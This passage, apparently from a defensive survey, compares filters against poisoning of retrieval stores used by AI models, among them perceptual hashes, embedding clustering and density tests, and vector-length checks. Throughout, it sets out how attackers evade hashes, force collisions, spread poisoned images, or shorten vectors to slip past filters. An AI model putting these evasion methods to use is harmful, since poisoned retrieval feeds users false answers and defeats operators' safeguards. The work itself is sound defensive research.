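To move the hash by a distance $T$, the attacker must change the picture by at least $T$. A change of exactly $T$ is enough if all of it goes into the 64 patterns that the hash measures and no pixel leaves the valid range. At the study's loosest threshold, $T = 1.6$, the minimum change averages 0.05 per pixel on a 32 by 32 picture. The attacker who could only compute hashes stayed within twice this minimum for 96% of pictures.

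Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the change an attacker needs, but it raises the number of false matches much faster. Jain and colleagues estimate that pHash, with 100,000 reference images, has a false positive rate of about 0.04% at a distance threshold of 6, 2.3% at 10 and 73% at 14. A defender who kept raising the threshold would flag most clean images before the attacker needed a change large enough to spoil the picture.

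NeuralHash was no more robust. With access to the network's internals, Struppek and colleagues attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures and changed the hash of every one. When they limited the changes to a few pixels, the attack still succeeded on 98.21% of pictures, altering 21.5 pixels on average. These rates count a single flipped bit as a success, which would evade an exact match but not a filter that tolerates a few differing bits. However, the attack also succeeded every time when they required more than half of the bits to flip, and the altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical.

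More recent hashes have the same weakness. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight learned hashes on ImageNet, MS-COCO photos and images generated by Stable Diffusion. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash evaded it in 98.6% of attempts on average, and attackers without access to its internals in 20.6%. Averaging the match decision over many slightly noisy copies of both images being compared lowered these rates to 43.8% and 18.0%, respectively.

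The full defence, DualShield, reduced the two rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. It relies on altering each reference image before publication so that later copies are easier to match, which assumes the attacker starts from the altered image. An attacker who poisons a vector store makes all the copies and can prepare every variant before the operator receives the first one, so only the averaging step would apply.

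The study also shows that a robust hash can be useless. One of the eight hashes was trained with a method designed to guarantee resistance to small changes, and attackers without access to its internals never evaded it, but it also matched every pair of unrelated images in the collision test.

### Forcing unrelated images to match

An attacker can also do the reverse and give an image the hash of a different picture. Struppek and colleagues built a list of target hashes from 20,580 photographs of dogs. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they chose the closest hash on the list and adjusted the picture to match all 96 bits. This worked for 90.81% of the pictures, with an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour.

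Choosing the nearest of 20,580 targets makes the task easier than matching one particular image. However, in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) reported exact collisions for nearly every pair of images and every type of hash they tried, including hand-designed ones, when the attacker knew the algorithm. They also attacked an earlier stage of the hash computation, so that the collisions carried over to other hash lengths or network designs.

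Secrecy protected PhotoDNA until its algorithm leaked. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that researchers soon demonstrated both evasion and forced collisions against it, and did the same against PDQ. An operator who uses a published hash should expect a determined attacker to be able to do either.

### Which injected copies a hash would group

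In a mass injection, the attacker's copies only need to differ from one another while staying close to the target query. They don't need to escape a fixed list of known images. This is an easier problem than the one Jain and colleagues studied, because the attacker chooses all the pictures.

An attacker could repeat the dirty-label attack, with the user's picture in all five entries, but re-save each copy at a different size or JPEG quality. SHA-256 would then find no match. The copies' pHash values would typically differ by only one or two bits, so a threshold of 10 would put nearly all of them in one group. If the filter keeps one entry per group, it should protect about as well as SHA-256 does against exact copies. That protection is limited, because one surviving entry was often enough for the attack to succeed.

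Suppose the five entries hold the original picture and four copies, one with a watermark, one cropped, one with a border and one mirrored. Based on the averages above, pHash at a distance of 10 would usually link the watermarked copy to the original, link the cropped one about half the time, and usually miss the bordered and mirrored ones. Three or four entries would remain, enough to fill every slot in a system that retrieves three. Whether all of them would still outrank the clean entries depends on how much each edit shifts the image's embedding.

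Deliberately optimised variants would be harder to group. Jain and colleagues attacked each of 100 images 50 times from different random starting points. The 50 resulting hashes were spread around the original's hash, typically about as far from one another as the detection threshold. They concluded that adding known variants to the database would not stop the attack. A filter that links any two images within the threshold and then merges overlapping groups might still collect some of the variants, but it would also chain unrelated images together.

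The clean-label attack would probably get past the hash as well, because its images come from a generative model and can be different pictures from the start. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a scale from a Meta document that classes pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA as "syntactic" methods and machine-learning methods as "semantic". pHash can link two versions of one photograph, but linking two photographs of the same building requires comparing embeddings.

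If an attacker instead generated one picture and optimised slightly different noise for each copy, a perceptual hash would probably group the copies together. The noise is meant to shift the image's embedding, and much of it would disappear when the hash shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels. No one seems to have published a test of this.

Operators could apply the hash only to retrieved results. A system could fetch the 20 highest-ranking entries, merge near-duplicates and pass the best three that remain to the model. This takes 190 comparisons per query and removes nothing from the store. Clean pictures of the same landmark will resemble each other more than random photographs do, so some false matches would remain.

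### Clean images that a hash would remove

Jain and colleagues also tested a database of 500,000 images, close to the size of the InfoSeek store. At their strictest thresholds, the share of images outside the database that wrongly matched one in it was 0.11% for PDQ, 0.16% for dHash, 0.17% for pHash and 6.44% for aHash. If the same rates held for a store of 481,782 pictures, pHash would wrongly match about 820 of them and aHash about 31,000, so the base-rate problem remains.

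Real stores also contain near-duplicates that belong there. *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* describes how the travel site Jetsetter used dHash to keep almost identical photos out of its search pages. Deleting such copies does little harm when the only aim is a tidy page of results, but in a store that answers questions, two similar pictures may carry different facts. A catalogue may show one shirt in red and in blue, and since dHash and pHash discard colour, both photographs could get nearly the same hash. If the filter keeps only the red one, it also removes the text about the blue shirt.

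Document collections are especially repetitive. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, a standard benchmark for sorting documents by type. They found that 35.2% of the 40,000 test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Their method filters for candidate pairs, then checks those more closely. An operator could do the same with a perceptual hash to find candidates and a slower full-resolution comparison to confirm them.

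Without that second check, a hash can match different documents or miss copies of the same one. Two digital invoices made from one template differ only in names and amounts, which are too small to show at 32 by 32 pixels, so the filter might delete a genuine invoice as a copy. Scanning the same page twice can shift and tilt it enough to change many bits of the hash. A forged invoice with one altered total would probably match the genuine one, but the hash doesn't show which to remove.

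An attacker can exploit this weakness by forcing collisions, and the harm depends on what the operator does with a match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of how image and text models represent the same content, removed duplicates from image collections drawn from Wikipedia and the web. It treated images as duplicates if their pHash values differed by at most 2 bits, and kept only the first. Under that rule, an attacker's colliding image is discarded if the clean image is already in the store. To get the clean image discarded instead, the attacker would have to upload the colliding image first, for instance before a company publishes a product photograph whose appearance is already known.

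Other rules put images already in the store at risk. If the filter deletes every member of a matching group, an attacker could remove a chosen clean image by uploading one image whose hash collides with it. A blocklist creates a similar problem. If an attacker gives a poisoned image the hash of a clean photograph, and the operator later finds the poison and blocks its hash, the filter would reject the clean photograph too. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer warned of this type of attack on the lookup table of a duplicate-detection service.

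McKeown and Buchanan report earlier findings that attacks transfer poorly between hand-designed and learned hashes. An operator could therefore delete an image only when pHash and a learned hash both match, which would force an attacker to produce both collisions in one image. This would also make evasion easier, since a copy that escaped either hash would stay in the store. Sending single-hash matches to a reviewer would avoid that but bring back the false alarms.

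## Clustering and density tests on embeddings: TrustRAG and its image counterparts

Perceptual hashes can't link different photographs of one subject, but an operator can do so by comparing the photographs' embeddings. The store already holds these embeddings, so the operator can search for poisoned images by looking at where the embeddings lie.

Several poisoned entries aimed at one query may form a cluster in embedding space that is denser than its surroundings, while a single image aimed at every query may be isolated, so a test for one pattern can miss the other. Most published measurements concern text, and only one study seems to have run such tests on poisoned images and reported figures.

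### Three ways to score a position

The simplest score is the distance from an embedding $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $x_{(k)}$:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

A large value marks $x$ as a density outlier. A very small value means that at least $k$ other items are very close to $x$, as in a clump.

One cut-off for the whole store works badly if some subjects are more crowded than others. A museum may hold 500 photographs of one building and three of another. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing an item's density with the density around its neighbours. It starts from a smoothed distance between $x$ and a neighbour $o$, which treats all very close items as equally close:

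$$r_k(x,o) = \max\{d_k(o),\ \lVert x-o\rVert\}$$

The density $\rho_k(x)$ is 1 divided by the average of $r_k(x,o)$ over the set $N_k(x)$ of the $k$ nearest neighbours. LOF is then the neighbours' average density divided by the item's own:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

A value near 1 means that $x$ lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a value well above 1 means that it lies in a sparser one.

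The Mahalanobis distance ignores neighbours and measures how far $x$ lies from the centre of the clean items, relative to how much those items vary in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the clean embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes many clean images because it has 295,296 distinct entries for 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size for CLIP models.

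A small example shows how the scores disagree. Suppose each embedding is a single number. Ten clean images lie at the integers from 1 to 10. An attacker adds a clump at 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and a lone image at 20. The table uses $k = 2$ and the mean (5.5) and standard deviation (2.87) of the clean images only.

| Images | Distance to second neighbour | LOF | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 1 and 10 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
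| Clean, at 2–4 and 7–9 | 1.0 | 0.83–1.61 | 0.52–1.22 |
| Clean, at 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 2.63 | 0.17 |
| Poisoned clump | 0.1–0.2 | 0.88–1.33 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Poisoned loner, at 20 | 11.0 | 7.00 | 5.05 |

A rule that flags LOF values above 3 catches the isolated poisoned image but misses the whole clump. Lowering the limit to 2 still misses the clump and also flags the two clean images beside it, because their neighbours are so tightly packed. The clump also has the lowest Mahalanobis distances in the store. A rule that flags second-neighbour distances below 0.3 catches the clump but misses the isolated image. An operator could run both kinds of rule, but the false alarms would add up.

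The same failure occurred in a test on text. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports an attack with 24 poisoned rules in a knowledge base for networked military devices. The study scores filters by F1, which combines missed poison with false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the poisoned items the filter flags, $FP$ the clean items it flags, and $FN$ the poisoned items it misses. LOF scored 0, as did DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups items with enough close neighbours and labels the rest as noise. Neither flagged any poisoned rule, because the poison lay near the centre of the queries and not in a sparse region.

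Two other methods did better, each finding 13 of the 24 poisoned rules. K-means divides items into a fixed number of groups, and isolation forest scores an item by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. Their F1 scores of 0.684 and 0.703 imply that k-means also flagged one clean rule and isolation forest flagged none. These figures are rough because there were only 24 poisoned rules, but they show that a standard outlier test can miss every poisoned item in a dense region.

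### How TrustRAG filters retrieved texts

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for poisoned texts that cluster tightly together. It examines only the texts the system retrieves for a query, usually five, and leaves the store unchanged. An encoder turns each text into an embedding, and k-means divides the embeddings into two groups. It picks two centres, assigns each embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The filter then flags the group whose members are most alike as suspicious.

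K-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the results, so this rule alone discards a lot of good evidence. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the rule kept only 52.6% of the texts when there was no attack.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added a check on wording. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, scaled from 0 to 1. Poisoned texts from one attacker overlap heavily because a language model wrote them all to support the same false answer, while genuine texts on one subject usually don't. The filter keeps a suspect group if its overlap is low. The thresholds were 0.25 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for cosine similarity.

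The table gives results on Natural Questions with five retrieved texts. The detection figures use the SimCSE encoder, and the attack success rates are for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows results after a second stage, in which the language model checks the remaining texts.

| Poisoned texts injected | F1 of the clustering filter | Clean texts kept | Attack success, no defence | After clustering | After both stages |
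|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | – | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 91.5% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 89.0% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 86.2% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 0 | – | 85.0% | – | – | – |

Clustering works very well against two or more poisoned texts, except that attacks succeeded more often with four than with three. This is probably because K-means has to divide five texts into two groups. It can split the four poisoned texts and pair one of them with the only clean text. The wording of that pair overlaps little, so the filter keeps both texts.

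The bottom row matters most in daily use, because almost all queries are unattacked. A retention rate of 85.0% means a false positive rate of 15%. The filter discarded 29% of the texts retrieved for unattacked queries on MS MARCO, another set of search questions, and 18% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The answers suffered less than the retrieved texts did. Without an attack, Llama's accuracy fell from 71% to 65% on Natural Questions but rose slightly on MS MARCO, from 79% to 81%.

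### When only one item is poisoned

A single poisoned text does not form a cluster that the filter can find. If the retriever fetched every injected text and the F1 score pools all queries, an F1 of 3.1% corresponds to a detection rate of about 2%. Turning off the wording check raises the detection rate to around 61%, but the filter also discards 45% of the clean texts. Zhou and colleagues accepted the low rate because they preferred to keep the clean evidence and leave a single poisoned text to the second stage.

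Attack success fell from 73% to 50% after the clustering stage alone, even though that stage removed almost none of the poison. Something else in the pipeline, perhaps a different prompt, probably accounts for most of the drop.

In the second stage, the language model writes what it already knows about the question. It then compares this with the retrieved texts, discards material that conflicts or reads like an instruction, and chooses the more reliable source. With one poisoned text, this cut the attack success rate from 50% to 9%. The full method takes about twice as long as the undefended system.

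The second stage depends on the model knowing the answer. Llama answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly without retrieval, but for their image benchmarks Ha and colleagues kept only questions that two vision-language models got wrong without retrieval. The model would have little knowledge with which to contradict a poisoned image on such questions, which are the kind people tend to build retrieval systems for.

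Zhou and colleagues tested only text and name image-text systems as future work. K-means would run unchanged on image embeddings, but ROUGE-L needs words, so an operator could apply it to the captions of image-text pairs. For images alone, a perceptual hash could replace ROUGE-L, and the filter would spare a tight cluster whose hashes differ. This would protect five genuine photographs of one landmark, but also five different pictures generated for the clean-label attack.

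### Setting the boundary separately for each query

A fixed similarity threshold such as 0.85 suits some subjects better than others. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a newer defence for text, calculates a threshold for each query. It retrieves ten texts where the system would normally use five. When two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then calculates each remaining text's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest jump.

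Suppose five texts have nearest-neighbour distances between 0.30 and 0.36, and the other five have distances of 0.70 or more. The largest jump runs from 0.36 to 0.70, so the threshold falls at the midpoint, 0.53. The algorithm merges texts into groups up to that distance and scores each group $C$ by

$$S = \cos(q, \mu_C)\cdot \log(|C|+1)\cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_C + \epsilon}$$

where $q$ is the query's embedding, $\mu_C$ the centre of the group, $\sigma_C$ the average distance of its members from that centre and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, compact group close to the query scores highest, and the filter deletes it if it has at least three members. If the threshold comes out above a preset cap, the filter forms no groups, which is meant to protect clean results.

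This method relies on poisoned texts lying closer to one another than to clean texts, which they did in 896 of 900 cases across three attacks and three sets of questions. In 862 cases, the clustering put all the poisoned texts into one group. With five poisoned texts per query, the filter removed between 87% and 100% of the retrieved poison and between 0% and 10% of the retrieved clean texts, depending on the attack and the dataset.

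Several features of the method would weaken it on images. Against the dirty-label version of Poisoned-MRAG, a filter that compares image embeddings would find five identical vectors, keep one pair and discard the rest as near-duplicates. The remaining pair could not belong to a group of three poisoned pairs, so it would reach the model, as one copy did after SHA-256 hashing. An attacker who adds only one or two entries would evade the filter for the same reason.

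Clean images could also look like a poisoned group. A query about the White House might retrieve ten genuine photographs of it, all relevant and close together. This group would score very highly, because the score rises with a group's relevance, size and compactness. Only the cap would prevent its deletion, and Jiao and colleagues estimated that cap on text.

### Removing similar images at scale: SemDeDup

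*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) removed images by embedding similarity on a far larger scale, though the aim was to train CLIP models on less data without losing accuracy. Its main dataset was LAION-440M, about 440 million image-text pairs from the web.

The method embeds each image with CLIP, divides the embeddings into 50,000 groups by k-means, and compares images only within a group. This takes about 5 trillion similarity calculations, whereas comparing every image with every other would take about 190 quadrillion. The method ignores captions and treats two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where the operator chooses $\varepsilon$. From each set of duplicates, it keeps the image least similar to the centre of its group and deletes the others.

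| Similarity that counts as a duplicate | Share of LAION-440M kept |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 79.6% |
| 0.97 | 72.1% |
| 0.93 | 63.4% |
| 0.876 | 49.9% |
| 0.835 | 39.8% |
| 0.795 | 30.5% |
| 0.74 | 19.8% |

Even the strictest threshold removed a fifth of the collection. One group contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "image not found" icon. At moderate thresholds, the method linked crops, recoloured versions and product photographs that several shops used. At looser thresholds, it linked different pictures of the same kind of thing.

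When Abbas and colleagues removed near-copies from a CLIP model's training set, the model lost no accuracy on ImageNet with 37% of the images gone and less than half a percentage point with 50% gone. A model that has seen thousands of flags learns little from one more, but deleting a picture from a store used to answer questions can also remove its caption. If a store the size of InfoSeek's had the same proportion of near-copies as LAION-440M, the strictest threshold would delete about 98,000 clean entries. Encyclopedia images probably repeat less often than web images, so the true figure should be lower.

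Later projects chose the threshold to suit the size of the dataset they wanted. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) set it by hand, keeping 63% of one LAION collection and 80% of DataComp, another web dataset. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied the approach to video clips, using 10,000 groups, and removed about 30% of the training data. None of these projects needed a false positive rate, since deleting a good image was acceptable, so their thresholds are a poor starting point for a security filter.

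Clean images in LAION are also crowded together. On average, an image's similarity to its closest match in the same group was 0.91, so a set of poisoned images with similarities around 0.9 would not be unusual there. A threshold of 0.97 can catch re-saved and lightly edited copies of one image, but catching different images of one subject would require a threshold so low that the method deletes half of LAION.

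The rule for choosing which copy to keep also matters. If a poisoned image closely resembles a genuine one, SemDeDup keeps whichever lies further from the centre of the group. An attacker could try to place the poisoned image further out so that the filter deletes the genuine one. The Cosmos project kept the clip with the highest resolution, and an attacker can also arrange for that to be the poisoned one. Keeping the older entry would usually be safer. No one seems to have tested any of these rules against poisoned images.

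A related text defence, *SeCon-RAG* (2025), runs k-means over the whole collection and drops documents that are too close to the centre of their group. This could catch a clump of poisoned entries big enough to pull a centre towards it. In a large store, however, five poisoned entries are unlikely to form their own group, and the items nearest a centre are mostly typical clean ones.

### The untested claim about universal images

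Density tests should be more useful against an image built to match every question. However, Ha and colleagues judged naive outlier detection on embeddings ineffective against their attacks, including one that uses such an image. They published detection rates for other filters, but for outlier detection they relied on a t-SNE plot of the embeddings and gave no rate.

T-SNE maps embeddings to two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. It doesn't preserve density or the distances between groups, so a point that appears inside a cluster in the plot may be an extreme outlier in the original space, or the reverse. The plot can suggest a hypothesis about an outlier test, but it can't replace the test.

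Neither of the methods that Ha and colleagues cite as outlier detection measures how isolated a stored embedding is. Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for poisoned examples in a classifier's training data. It collects the network's internal activations for all examples with the same label, splits them into two groups by k-means and treats the smaller group as suspect if the split looks unnatural. A vector store has no class labels to divide its images by, and a single universal image would hardly form a group. The other method, STRIP, blends a suspicious input with other images and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays unusually stable.

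The universal image will probably stand out, because the attack moves it out of CLIP's image region towards the text region. If it reached the exact centre of the captions, its average similarity to other images would be about 0.22, against 0.47 for ordinary images, based on the averages Liang and colleagues measured.

The attacker doesn't have to go that far. According to Abbas and colleagues, LAION's curators kept only image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.28, so a correct image may score only about 0.3 against its text. Ha and colleagues found that their poisoned images were 31% more similar to the query than the correct ones on one benchmark and 41% on the other. That would put a poisoned image at roughly 0.4.

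An image can reach an average similarity of 0.4 to captions and still look ordinary by some measures, such as its average similarity to other images. Let $u$ be the direction of the average image embedding, and $v$ the part of the average caption's direction that is perpendicular to $u$. From Liang and colleagues' figures, an ordinary image has a component of about 0.69 along $u$ and, on average, 0 along $v$. Adding a component of 0.36 along $v$ raises its average similarity to captions from 0.15 to 0.40. Since $0.69^2 + 0.36^2 \approx 0.60$, both components fit within a vector of length 1, so the image can keep its normal average similarity of 0.47 to the other images.

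A test of average similarity would then miss it, but the Mahalanobis distance might not. If the two regions are as separate as Liang and colleagues found, clean images should vary little along $v$, and a component of 0.36 would be many standard deviations from their mean. The nearest-neighbour distance is harder to predict. Ha and colleagues started their universal image from random noise, so it probably has no close neighbours among photographs, but an attacker could start from a real photograph to keep some.

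No published study appears to have measured this with $d_k$, LOF or Mahalanobis distance. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) does measure detection of such universal items, but mainly by counting how many queries retrieve them. The test would need only the attack's images, a clean store and the three formulas. An operator would have to run it with the store's own encoder, because Ha and colleagues found that a universal image optimised for CLIP moved substantially when a different encoder embedded it.

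### How attackers weaken the signal

An attacker who uses mass injection can weaken the clump by starting each entry from a different picture. How much this helps depends on how close an entry must be to the query to rank at the top. Suppose every poisoned embedding has similarity $s$ to the query $q$, and write each as $e_i = s\,q + \sqrt{1-s^2}\,r_i$, where $r_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $q$. The similarity between two of them is

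$$e_i \cdot e_j = s^2 + (1-s^2)\, r_i \cdot r_j$$

If the pictures have nothing in common apart from their closeness to the query, the second term is about 0 and the similarity between them is $s^2$. When the query is an image, $s$ might have to be 0.85 for the poisoned pictures, which gives 0.72. Under the same assumption, clean photographs with a similarity of 0.80 to the query would have a similarity of 0.64 to each other. The poisoned group is then only slightly tighter, and genuine photographs of one building usually have more in common than their closeness to the query, which narrows or reverses the difference.

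When the query is a typed question, as in Ha and colleagues' system, $s$ is only around 0.4, so $s^2$ is about 0.16, well below the average similarity of 0.47 between unrelated photographs. Matching the same question therefore doesn't force poisoned images to cluster, and a filter like TrustRAG's could find them only if the attacker had made them similar for some other reason.

Results on text suggest that varied poison helps attackers a little but doesn't defeat every clustering defence. Zhou and colleagues wrote poisoned texts that varied in meaning, logic and style. With all five retrieved texts poisoned, attack success against the full defence rose from 1% to 8% on Natural Questions. Those figures include the defence's second stage, so the clustering step alone may have lost more. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested RAGDefender, a clustering defence that also counts repeated words,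 against poison spread over several groups. With ten poisoned passages for every clean one, attack success was 18%, compared with 99% without a defence. Counting repeated words may explain part of this resilience, and images have no direct equivalent.

The one published measurement on images concerns the attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which targets stores of medical images that the system searches by comparing a patient's scan with stored scans. Without knowing the queries, the attacker divides a sample of similar images into 40 groups, chooses one image near the centre of each group and adjusts its pixels slightly to bring it closer to that centre. The poisoned images end up scattered across the store, each surrounded by genuine ones.

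The study then clustered the stored images and removed both unusually dense groups and sparse ones. On chest X-rays encoded with CLIP, this reduced the share of queries with a poisoned image ranked first only from 32.6% to 30.9%, and the share with at least one in the top five from 75.9% to 72.9%. The study gives no detection rate or false positive rate, but removing most of the 40 poisoned images should have reduced these figures much further.

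Density tests are hard to apply to chest X-rays. The images all show the same anatomy, so clean embeddings already form tight groups, and a threshold strict enough to flag a few poisoned images would also flag many clean ones. The tests might work better on a store of varied photographs, although an attacker could still try to place poisoned images near the centre of a popular subject's cluster.

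The same study also tested an anomaly filter that compares the retrieved images only with one another and removes the outliers. The share of queries with a poisoned image ranked first fell from 32.6% to 29.6%, but the share with at least one in the top three rose from 60.7% to 62.4%. Such an increase can happen when a filter removes a clean image and a poisoned one moves up to take its place. The poisoned X-rays lay close to the centres of their groups, so the filter was unlikely to flag them as outliers.

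## Vector length as a warning sign: from adversarial passages to images

Density tests on normalised CLIP embeddings compare only directions, because every stored vector has length 1. Some text retrievers keep the original lengths, and poisoned items in those systems have stood out by length alone.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked retrievers with passages built to match as many questions as possible. They started each one from a random passage and swapped one token at a time, keeping swaps that raised the passage's average score against a group of sample questions. The results were unreadable strings of words. When fifty of them were added to about 2.7 million clean passages, Contriever, a model that ranks passages by dot product, returned at least one in its top 20 for 99.4% of test questions from Natural Questions.

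### Why a longer vector scores higher

The dot product of a query $q$ and an item $p$ is

$$q \cdot p = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The query's length is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the item's length does. One passage cannot point towards many different questions at once, which limits the cosine an attacker can reach. A longer vector raises the score for every question with a positive cosine. A poisoned item beats a genuine one whenever

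$$\frac{\lVert p_{\text{poison}} \rVert}{\lVert p_{\text{genuine}} \rVert} > \frac{\cos\theta_{\text{genuine}}}{\cos\theta_{\text{poison}}}$$

Suppose the query has length 1, the genuine item has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and the poisoned item has length 3 and a cosine of 0.4. The poisoned item ranks above the genuine one by dot product because it is three times as long, and it only needs to be more than twice as long.

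| Ranking rule | Genuine item | Poisoned item | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.80 | 1.20 | Poisoned |
| Dot product, lengths capped at 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Poisoned |
| Dot product, lengths capped at 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Genuine |
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.40 | Genuine |
| Euclidean distance (smaller wins) | 0.63 | 2.76 | Genuine |

Cosine similarity divides out vector length, so long vectors lose their advantage. Once a store has normalised its vectors, nobody can tell from them which ones were originally long.

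### Limits on length in text stores

Zhong and colleagues tested the capping rule from the table, which they call norm clipping. It shortens any vector longer than a limit $\alpha$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$E_{\text{clip}} = E \cdot \frac{\min(\lVert E \rVert, \alpha)}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

| Limit $\alpha$ | Attack success (top 20) | Retrieval accuracy without an attack (top 20) |
|---|---|---|
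| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Near 0 (same as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping passage vectors to a length of 1.75 stopped nearly all of the attack and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Switching to cosine similarity lowered it by 6.9 points, so the lengths of clean passage vectors held some useful information in this model. Clipping doesn't flag anything, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate, and the poisoned passages stay in the store.

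The same study scored the passages with GPT-2, an older language model, much as a perplexity filter does. The scores separated ten adversarial passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. They are less useful when the poisoned text is readable, as with PoisonedRAG. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes an attacker who corrupts the retriever's training data so that grammar mistakes act as a trigger. The injected passages are ordinary text with a few errors, and GPT-2 scores did not easily separate them from clean ones.

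Length is also a much stronger sign for some retrievers than for others. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) repeated the attack without using any sample questions and measured the vectors. Under Contriever, the adversarial passages had a length of 8.51, against 1.69 for normal ones. At those lengths, an adversarial passage with a cosine of only 0.16 can outrank a genuine one with a cosine of 0.8. Under Dragon+, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of 8%. The length check was therefore weaker for Dragon+, but it was also less needed because the attack had little effect on that retriever.

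An attacker who knows about the check can trade some success for shorter vectors. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a stronger attack on text search, tested a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than the longest clean one. The filter caught the standard attack, but adding a penalty for vector length to the attacker's objective let some passages through. At least one of them appeared in the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries on the targeted topic. That is far below the attack's near-total success on Contriever models without a filter, but well above earlier attacks, which scored about 0%. The threshold must also be measured on a clean store, because long poisoned vectors already present would raise it.

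Ranking by cosine similarity doesn't solve the problem either. The same study added ten optimised passages about an invented phone brand to a collection of more than 8 million. With E5, a retriever that uses cosine similarity, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of phone-related queries, but for none when the passages were plain advertising text. These attacks work through direction alone, so a length check can't detect them.

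### CLIP image embeddings before normalisation

An operator who runs CLIP can record the length of $Wf$, the vector before the final division, for each image. It is unknown whether this length would reveal a poisoned image, because no published study appears to have compared the raw lengths of clean and adversarial CLIP image embeddings. Measurements of clean images suggest that a simple upper limit on length would work badly.

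According to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), CLIP's raw image embeddings lie in a shell shaped like a stretched sphere, whose centre is away from the origin. An embedding's length, measured from the origin, therefore depends on both the offset of the centre and the image's place on the shell. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2025), which uses raw length to help judge photographic quality, found that lengths varied a lot between kinds of image even when the quality was similar. A length limit set on product photographs might therefore flag half of a collection of landscapes.

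Unusual images may even have shorter vectors. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) compared raw length with conformity, the average cosine similarity between an embedding and the others in a collection. On a large CLIP model the correlation was +0.86, so more typical images tended to have longer vectors. After whitening, which recentres the embeddings and rescales them to vary equally in every direction, the correlation was −0.66, so more typical images tended to have shorter vectors. The length of a whitened vector is the original embedding's Mahalanobis distance from the centre.

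Other image encoders show a similar pattern. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trained two encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and found that they gave substantially shorter vectors to pictures from a related set with different classes. Adversarial passages had longer vectors, so a filter copied from text, with a maximum length but no minimum, would miss these pictures.

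The two kinds of test can also conflict. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that for several vision models, one of them based on CLIP, the length of an unnormalised vector strongly influences its Mahalanobis outlier score. Shrinking the outliers' vectors to about half their length made every outlier pass as ordinary. An operator who applies the Mahalanobis test to unnormalised vectors should check length separately.

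There is a further reason to doubt that poisoned images would be long. When the attacker optimises cosine similarity, the gradient with respect to the embedding $v$ is

$$\nabla_v \cos(q,v) = \frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert}\left(\frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert} - \cos(q,v)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

This vector is perpendicular to $v$. The attack turns the embedding towards the query, and stretching the embedding doesn't help. Any change in raw length is a side effect of how the encoder responds to the altered pixels, and could be an increase or a decrease.

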